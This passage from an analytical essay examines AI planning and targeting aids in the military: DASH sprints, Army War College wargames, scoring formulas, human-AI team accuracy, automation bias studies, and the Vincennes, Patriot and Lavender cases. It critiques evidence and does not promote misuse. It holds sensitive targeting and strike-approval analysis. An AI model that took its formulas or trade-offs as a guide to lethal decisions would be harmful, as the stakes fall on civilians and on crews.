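The 97% figure measures plans written by software, not the performance of a human-AI team. Both earlier sprints compared people working alone with people using the tools, but their published accuracy figures also cover only the software. An officer could improve on the software's plans by catching the remaining 3% of errors, or make them worse by "correcting" good ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests battle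 managers expected to edit the plans, but Henley gives no viability rate for the edited plans.

Neither account of DASH 3 explains how judges decided that a plan was viable, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how many plans they scored. The software accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Weather was mostly missing because the simulation could not fully represent it, so staff announced events such as airfield closures themselves. A closed airfield is a much simpler problem than a cloud between an infrared sensor and its target, so the sprint may not have tested whether developers had fixed the error from DASH 2.

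The Air Force ran the experiment, judged it and published the results, and it has an interest in showing that its programme works, though Ohlund volunteered most of the caveats. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software performed each of the 13 steps correctly 97% of the time, its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors.

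The Air Force began linking the steps in May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH. The tools identified possible actions, matched weapons to them and built the full plans, with different companies' software handling different stages. A captain said in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could now finish five or six. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data was still being analyzed and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither article gives a viability rate. That rate matters more here than in the earlier sprints because a mistake by the first tool can carry over into the next two.

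Another sprint, in July 2026, compared runs with and without the companies' tools, changed the rules of engagement during play and set problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the tools freed up the operators' attention but gives no figures for speed or quality. The 2026 rounds have made the tests more realistic but have not yet confirmed the 97% figure.

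### Staff officers with a language model

At the US Army War College, the problem was how officers used a plausible plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame on 18 July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

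Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this only after 30 minutes of play, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team had anchored on the first draft and nearly lost the game because of the delay. A simple check of the plan against the available forces would probably have exposed the flaw at once, which is a good argument for putting a rule-based checker between the language model and the staff.

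In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and the AI did not raise it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to a consideration absent from its inputs. That conclusion is too strong to rest on one omission by a 2024 model, especially one the students also made. The exercise does suggest that a staff should not rely on such a tool to find what the staff has overlooked unless someone asks it to look.

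Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also report that language models in War College experiments with US Army Northern Command staff were unreliable at computation and reasoning about geography. Newer models are far more capable, so these failures may already be out of date. The player's deference to a flawed plan is more likely to persist and could grow as plans become more convincing. The article advises planners to work on a problem themselves before consulting the AI.

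*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an older Army trial with a more encouraging result. Two teams of eight officers at Fort Leavenworth took part, one planning by hand and the other using a set of aids that included a planning program called CADET. The experimenters feared that the aids would make planning formulaic but found no evidence of this. They thought that exploring more options quickly might even make officers more inventive. With only one team using each method, though, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

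### Thousands of options and the rules that rank them

A long list of options can include a useful one that nobody would have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop during DASH 2 that his instinct was to investigate an object with a reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. This is a strong reason to let software search widely, particularly across services whose equipment the user barely knows.

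But nobody can read the whole list. An officer who had an hour to settle all 20 problems would have 0.6 seconds for each of the 6,000 solutions. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping AI's tasks narrow enough that operators know roughly what a good answer looks like. That helps them check the options they see, but the ranking still determines which few they see.

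In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to shape the decision, from a human "on the loop", who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made recommendations and sorted, prioritised and sequenced them. The people who write the ranking formula for an on-the-loop system make part of the commander's decision in advance.

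The formula in the Swedish program is short enough to show how:

score = enemy strength that breaks through + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

A lower score is better. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength removes it from the breakthrough and adds it to enemy losses, which lowers the score by 1.1. Losing one more unit of one's own strength raises the score by only 0.2. The program will therefore rank a plan higher if it sacrifices up to 5.5 more units of friendly strength to destroy one more unit of the enemy's. That might be right for the last battalion in front of a city, but it would be a very bad trade for one that has to fight again next week.

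Corbett's prototype awards 0.45 points for each enemy soldier killed and deducts 0.50 for each friendly death, with a bonus of 5 for destroying the enemy unit. If a squad of ten kills ten enemies and loses nine of its own, it earns 5 points, before small adjustments for movement. A squad that stays out of the fight earns roughly nothing. The reward table has no entry for civilians, although the simulated battle takes place in a village. These are early values for one type of mission, and Corbett publishes them, but a lieutenant who saw only "recommended route" on a screen would not know they existed.

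Even an agreed safety limit leaves room for judgement. In an example from Bagci and colleagues, a planner tolerates a broken limit in at most 5% of missions and faces two equally likely situations, A and B. A risky plan is worth 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan is worth 0.8, and it never breaks a limit in A but breaks one 10% of the time in B. Standing down is worth 0.3 and is always safe.

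| How the software applies the 5% limit | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average value | Violations in the worse situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| On average across A and B | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| In A and B separately | Cautious | Stand down | 0.55 | 0% |

The second and third rows both meet the "at most 5%" limit, but which one the programmer intended would matter a great deal to the crews flying in situation B. The risk is also hard to estimate, because the software needs at least 59 trial runs without a violation to establish with 95% confidence that a plan stays within the limit. A program that never collects those runs will have a perfect safety record only because it recommends standing down in every situation.

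A staff can find out how much the choice of weights matters by ranking the same options again with different weights. If the same plan still ranks first, the commander can largely ignore the formula. If doubling the weight on friendly losses puts another plan first, the commander needs to know that before choosing.

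## When a human with AI does better than either alone

A person working with an AI can do better than either alone only if the two make their mistakes on different cases and the person can tell whose answer to use when they disagree. The second condition becomes demanding when the AI is more accurate than the person.

### A formula for the team

Suppose an analyst has to say whether each object in a set of images is a missile launcher. The analyst forms a view, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Four numbers describe this team:

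- *h* is the share of cases the analyst gets right alone;
- *a* is the share the AI gets right alone;
- *c* is the chance that a mistaken analyst adopts correct advice;
- *w* is the chance that a correct analyst adopts wrong advice.

In the vocabulary of *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), *c* measures correct AI reliance and *w* measures over-reliance. A low *c* points to algorithm aversion and a high *w* to automation bias. If the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's, then:

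team accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ac*

The first term covers cases that the analyst and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where only the analyst is right and keeps that answer, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the analyst switches to its answer. Cases that both get wrong add nothing, because the analyst has no reason to reconsider when the AI agrees.

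The team beats the AI alone only if the analyst corrects the AI in more cases than they overrule it when it was right, which means *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) must exceed (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *c*).

Suppose an analyst who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time both assess 1,000 images. Both are right on 630, only the AI on 270, only the analyst on 70, and neither on 30. A sceptical analyst adopts 55% of the AI's correct advice and 9% of its wrong advice. This analyst corrects about 64 of the AI's mistakes but rejects about 122 of its correct answers, so the team scores 84%, well above the analyst's 70% but below the AI's 90%.

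A more receptive analyst adopts 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. Bad advice misleads this analyst more than three times as often, yet the team scores 92%, because it gains 49 corrections and loses only 27 correct answers. The AI is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements, so an analyst who resists its advice misses many corrections. Even an analyst who never adopted bad advice would have to accept 74% of the good advice to match the AI.

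An analyst who cannot tell good advice from bad will adopt both at the same rate, so *c* equals *w*. The team's accuracy then lies between 70% and the AI's 90%. Encouraging the analyst to trust the AI more moves the team's accuracy towards 90% but not above it.

For the same reason, how often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice. They score 100% if all the advice they reject is wrong, and 33% if all of it is correct.

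### When both make the same mistakes

Independent errors are as generous an assumption for an analyst and an AI as they are for two sensors, since a blurred image is hard for both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for the chance that both are wrong:

(1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + *ρ*√(*h*(1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *a*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and rises as more of them coincide. For the receptive analyst, the results are:

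| Correlation | Only the analyst is right | Only the AI is right | Both are wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 27.0% | 3.0% | 92.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 22.9% | 7.1% | 89.7% |
| 0.51 | 0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 88.0% |

A correlation of 0.3 is enough to lower the team's accuracy to just below the AI's 90%. The last row shows the highest correlation possible at these accuracies, where the analyst makes every mistake the AI makes and can only do harm by overruling it.

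Human and model errors can have a correlation of about 0.3. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people with questions on long documents, facts, expert knowledge and deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority of people chose the right answer on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. That share would have been about 15.5% if their errors were independent, so the correlation was close to 0.3.

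Someone who always knew which answer to pick could still have reached about 78%. The best rule the researchers tried reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The rules relied on confidence, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The participants were laypeople, so experts might have corrected more errors.

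Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found that human and AI errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. They prove that overlap is especially a problem for someone who does not know how accurate the AI is. If the errors are negatively correlated and the AI is at least somewhat informative, there is always a cautious way to use it that beats ignoring it. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap. Maven's users were probably in this position after the switch from Claude.

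The order of work can also create overlap between the human's and the AI's answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors an assistant built on GPT-4, which analysed each case either before or after the doctor did. In a sample of 58 cases, the assistant's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time if the assistant had. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found a similar effect in forecasting. A language model's contribution to an existing forecast roughly halved if the model was given that forecast first. An officer who wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

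A whole staff can lose its independence too. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), AI adds a new kind of social influence to group forecasting, because many people can privately consult the same source. If five officers agree after each has asked the same model, the commander has far fewer than five independent opinions.

### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

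On average, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it.

One set of experiments in the review produced both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. The scores are consistent with this. People would score 69% on the hotel reviews if they sided with the AI in 78% of disagreements, chosen at random, but siding with it at random could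 not produce 90% on the birds at any rate.

Most of the AI in that review predated today's language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

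The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier, manual review makes it unlikely that misreading produced the pattern. A bigger limitation is that the shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, against 451 for the comparison with people alone. Most researchers, in other words, measured whether AI helps people and not whether people help the AI. (The DASH sprints left a different gap, with no published accuracy figures for the teams.)

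In the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference tools, 82% when the AI assistant gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The assistant alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the teams could be due to chance. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten suitable studies. The gains were very uncertain, and the teams did not always beat the AI alone.

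*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a team that had little chance of outperforming its AI model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 cases, and most of the doctors were also wrong on the other four. With the model's help, the number of cases that most senior doctors got right rose from 23 to 33, including one the model had missed, but this was still fewer than the model got right alone.

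Older models made more mistakes that people could correct. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled doctors' diagnoses with those of five models from GPT-4's generation on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups diagnosed cases more accurately than groups of only doctors or only models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time.

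The two sets of cases are too different to establish a trend, but the formula implies one. If the AI in the launcher example were right 99% of the time, even an analyst who never followed bad advice would have to accept nearly 98% of the good advice to match the AI's accuracy.

### Arrangements that help

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and the person chose between the two answers. The 2026 update found better results where they handled different parts of the task. That comparison is exploratory because the experiments also differed in other ways, but the result makes sense, since a person who never has to second-guess the AI's part cannot wrongly overrule it.

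The benefit also depends on how the work is divided. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break the questions it was least certain about into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on difficult science questions and did not change on detecting deception. When asked whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about the conversation's subject, such as gardening, but none about the AI's behaviour. A staff would do better to divide a problem itself than to have the model do it.

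Managing stock is a more successful example. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), optimisation software fed its results to a language model, and a person made the final choice after seeing the output of both. These teams scored about 10% higher than whichever did better with just the software, the person or the language model.

In another arrangement, the person doesn't have to judge the AI's advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI answer independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person breaks the tie. On six existing datasets, including geopolitical forecasts and deepfake videos, this method was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people. It also cut costs by 28% to 44%.

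If errors are independent, the method scores 87% on the launcher figures, which is better than a vote of three analysts (78%) but worse than the AI alone (90%). If the analysts were right 85% of the time instead of 70%, it would score 95%. The method therefore suits partners of similar accuracy. Forecasting now looks like a good candidate, because *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post by the people who run that benchmark, puts the best models roughly level with the best human forecasters.

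Even a clearly weaker partner can improve a forecast if software sets the weights. Tiwari and colleagues started with forecasts that markets, crowds and statistical models had already made on 4,974 questions. The best language model's error was about 25% higher than that of these forecasts, yet adding the language models' forecasts cut the error by 3.35%. The software based the weights on past results, so nobody had to decide case by case which forecast to trust.

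### Which military tasks resemble the tests

Checking Maven's yellow boxes is probably the closest match to the tasks studied. The 2024 review included the classification of satellite images, and deciding whether a box contains a launcher is also a classification task. Searching a long radar or sonar recording resembles a task in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), in which people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Everyone improved with the AI, but the AI alone did better than every team. The AI's suggestions seemed to steer people towards the criteria used to make the answer key, so this comparison may make the AI look better than it is.

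Intelligence analysts also have to judge whether an image is genuine. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) covers 2,544 judgements of real and AI-generated images by 32 analysts, whereas many of the general experiments used students or online workers. Geopolitical forecasting resembles estimating what an opponent will do next, and stock management resembles military supply.

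The match is much weaker for choosing a course of action. Experiments need a correct answer to score against, and a choice between two workable plans with different risks may not have one, so *h* and *a* have no clear meaning. Drafting the plans may suit teams better. In the 2024 review, teams did better at creating content than at making decisions. When creating content, their average gain over the better of the human or AI alone was 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

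In war, an enemy who builds decoys is trying to fool the analyst and the software at the same time, which raises the correlation between their errors. Accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare, because software that never flags anything is right almost every time.

### Why keep a less accurate person

Replacing the sceptical analyst with the AI alone would raise accuracy from 84% to 90%. There are still good reasons to keep a person in the decision, the most basic being that a commander has the legal power to order an attack and software does not. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In those settings the useful comparison is between the team and the person alone, and the team usually does better.

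A person may also know things that the software does not. A liaison officer might have telephoned to say that aid trucks will use a certain road tonight, and no database contains the call. Such knowledge helps the person in cases the AI gets wrong, so it lowers the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's. Experiments like that of Zöller and colleagues, which gave doctors and models the same text, cannot measure this advantage. A force that relies on it could measure it in realistic trials, where it should raise the team's accuracy.

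Some mistakes are also far worse than others. Suppose a strike requires the analyst and the AI to separately identify an object as a launcher, and that the analyst's 70% accuracy and the AI's 90% accuracy apply to both launchers and harmless objects. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless objects approved for attack falls from 10% under the AI alone to 3%, while the share of real launchers approved falls from 90% to 63%. If half the objects are launchers, overall accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, which a commander might reasonably accept to spare civilians.

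Responsibility is a weaker argument if the aim is to prevent mistakes. An officer who approves every recommendation has a *c* and a *w* of 1, which makes the team as accurate as the AI. The officer is then answerable for a strike that nobody has checked. To find out whether an officer does more than approve, a force has to test the officer on cases where the AI is wrong, and ordinary trials contain few of them. At the accuracies in the launcher example, a trial of 100 images would include only about seven in which the analyst had the right answer and the AI did not.

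## Trusting machine advice too much or too little

Telling analysts to doubt their target-recognition software tends to replace automation bias with algorithm aversion, and telling them to trust it tends to do the reverse. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the system is right, avoids both errors, but a force must find out which error its analysts are making before it can correct it. This is difficult because the usual measures of trust can misclassify agreement as distrust or fail to detect blind approval.

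### How each error arises

Automation bias takes two forms, errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). Both usually happen because people check less, which is tempting when the machine is nearly always right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had grown so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot driving software that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

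More accurate software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people failed to catch mistakes more often with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row has had no practice at spotting a wrong one.

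Algorithm aversion often starts when people see a system fail. They lose trust in it even if it is normally very reliable, according to research reviewed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). They also become more cautious as the stakes rise, and are less inclined to take advice when they are sure of their own answer.

To measure either error, researchers need a task with a known answer. They record a person's first answer, show the AI's advice, and record the final answer. When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes:

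| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| AI is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

This table should exclude trials in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because the person has nothing to accept or reject. Researchers also need to know how people respond to the same advice from a human. Someone who ignores a colleague's correction as readily as a computer's is stubborn rather than distrustful of algorithms.

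### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

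In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI tools. The estimated chance of switching rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete novices are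 wary of AI, beginners think they understand it, and experienced users know where it fails.

However, the 25% includes people who rightly abandoned a wrong answer, so not every switch was an error. Participants were also very bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when tossing a coin would have produced 2.5. It is quite reasonable for someone who is more or less guessing to defer to a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

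There is better evidence that experience improves the use of advice. Among people who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. However, few participants had much background in AI. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

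The survey also compared different people at one point in time rather than following anyone as they learned, so it does not show that an introductory course makes soldiers overconfident. The worry is reasonable, though, and a force could check it cheaply by testing recruits before and after such a course.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

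Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of 516 trials, and civilians in 9.0% of 1,592. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

The four percentages are shares of all trials, including those with good advice, so they don't measure how likely a cadet is to follow wrong advice. In a separate analysis of the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

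The 44% and 45% are probably much less alarming than they look, because the trial counts are too high to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice of any kind. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a two-way answer only about half the time, which would leave about 262 rounds. The reported 516 is close to the larger number, and the civilian total of 1,592 is likewise close to the 1,560 expected for all AI advice.

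The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI simply agreed with the participant. If a cadet and the AI were both right and the cadet kept the answer, the trial would count as "algorithm aversion". If cadets were right on 77% of their first answers, as they had been during practice, and half the advice was correct, about 199 of their 229 apparent rejections would be agreement. The other 30 would be real rejections, out of about 59 trials in which the AI offered a correct answer to a cadet who was wrong.

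This estimate is rough because practice had no time limit and small changes in the assumptions alter it considerably. Still, the nearly identical figures of 44% and 45% are weak evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. They are even weaker evidence for the paper's claim that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so any reluctance they had was probably about changing their minds in general.

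The difference in following wrong advice is more reliable. People could switch from a right answer to a wrong one only when the advice contradicted them, so cases where the advice matched their first answer cannot inflate the 20 cadet errors or the 143 civilian errors. If cadets were right more often at first, they also had more chances to be misled.

The reason cadets did better is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets scored 77% during practice and could usually do the task, while the civilians scored 52% and mostly could not. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The cadets were more often male (72% against 43%) and more often studied science or engineering. The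 course director emailed 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered received a little course credit.

The cadets' advantage remained after the analysis adjusted for some of this. But neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. This weakens the case that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, though an analysis with so few cadet errors could easily miss a real effect. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says the results suggest training could reduce automation bias. He adds that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

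The experiment could not measure errors of omission at all. When participants received no recommendation, they also had no chance to revise their answer.

### Approving a strike on an AI's advice

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a replica of a real targeting system's interface and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a human officer than from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed.

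The second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike, according to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated the difference between the two sources and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

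This is good evidence that these personnel did not defer to a computer merely because it was a computer, but much weaker evidence that they would have caught a bad recommendation. To test that, the researchers would have had to include strikes they knew to be mistaken and count how many participants approved them. The abstract, Shereshevsky's account and the University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describe a comparison between AI and human sources, but none mentions deliberately wrong recommendations.

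Comparing how often officers approve strikes on human and AI advice could hide overreliance on the AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that only 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 60 on a human's advice and 50 on an AI's. The comparison would show algorithm aversion, because officers are more reluctant to follow the AI, but they would still have approved at least ten unjustified strikes on its advice.

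The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. Officers may have used the source data to judge each strike better, as the abstract's phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests, or they may have found the AI more convincing because it seemed thorough. Only the first would help if the data were wrong. Approval also rose with factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence, including vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics, according to the reader's summary. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study with clear limitations.

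### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship used AEGIS, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's own missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew seemed not to recognise the information. But the cadet study says the crew rejected the system's output. If so, the shootdown would be a clear case of algorithm aversion.

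The official record contradicts the claim that the crew that shot down the Iran Air flight rejected a correct identification from the AEGIS system. In an endorsement printed with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agrees that the sensor data was accurate. But he writes that AEGIS was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft, which was left to human judgement, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14.

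Crowe describes two mistakes with the data. An operator aimed the equipment that queries aircraft identification signals at the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both military and civilian aircraft used, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The equipment then registered a military code, possibly from another aircraft, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the F-14 label.

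The crew also misread the altitude. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, a crew member reported that it was descending when it was climbing. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large display whether a contact was climbing or descending, and more generally redesigning the displays to support fast decisions.

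When the crew misread the altitude, it failed to use accurate data. Its mistake with the stray code was closer to excessive trust, since it accepted a reading without establishing which aircraft had sent it. "Algorithm aversion" describes neither mistake very well. The crew expected an attack, which probably shaped how it read both signals, a form of confirmation bias. The captain had less than five minutes to decide while his ship was fighting small boats. Crowe thought that neither mistake had been critical.

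Crowe was not a detached judge. He had initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. However, his statement about what AEGIS could do is technical, and it fits the crew's reliance on the identification code.

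The US Army's Patriot missile batteries are a clearer example of excessive trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which would fit two out of 11. The other nine may have been successes. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, credited Patriot with shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth.

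The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS had very similar automatic functions, but the two services used them differently. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying each contact, even when the system could do it alone. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Patriot training consisted of rote drills and neglected higher-level judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

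In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a crew member who could have refused confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified contact. Overtrust was only one cause. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board also blamed poorly performing identification systems and an inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the radar against.

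A test like the one at West Point would probably not have revealed this problem in advance, because the cadets decided for themselves how far to trust the advice, whereas the Army had largely made that decision for the Patriot crews. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin make a similar point about procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and training operators to be more sceptical would put them in conflict with their orders.

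### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The most serious allegation of overtrust concerns Lavender, Israeli software that, according to the NZ Herald, gives Palestinians in Gaza a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war and that many operators reportedly approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

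The allegations about Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza come from +972 Magazine. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises them, including a claim that personnel ignored a false positive rate of 10%. If that means one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue.

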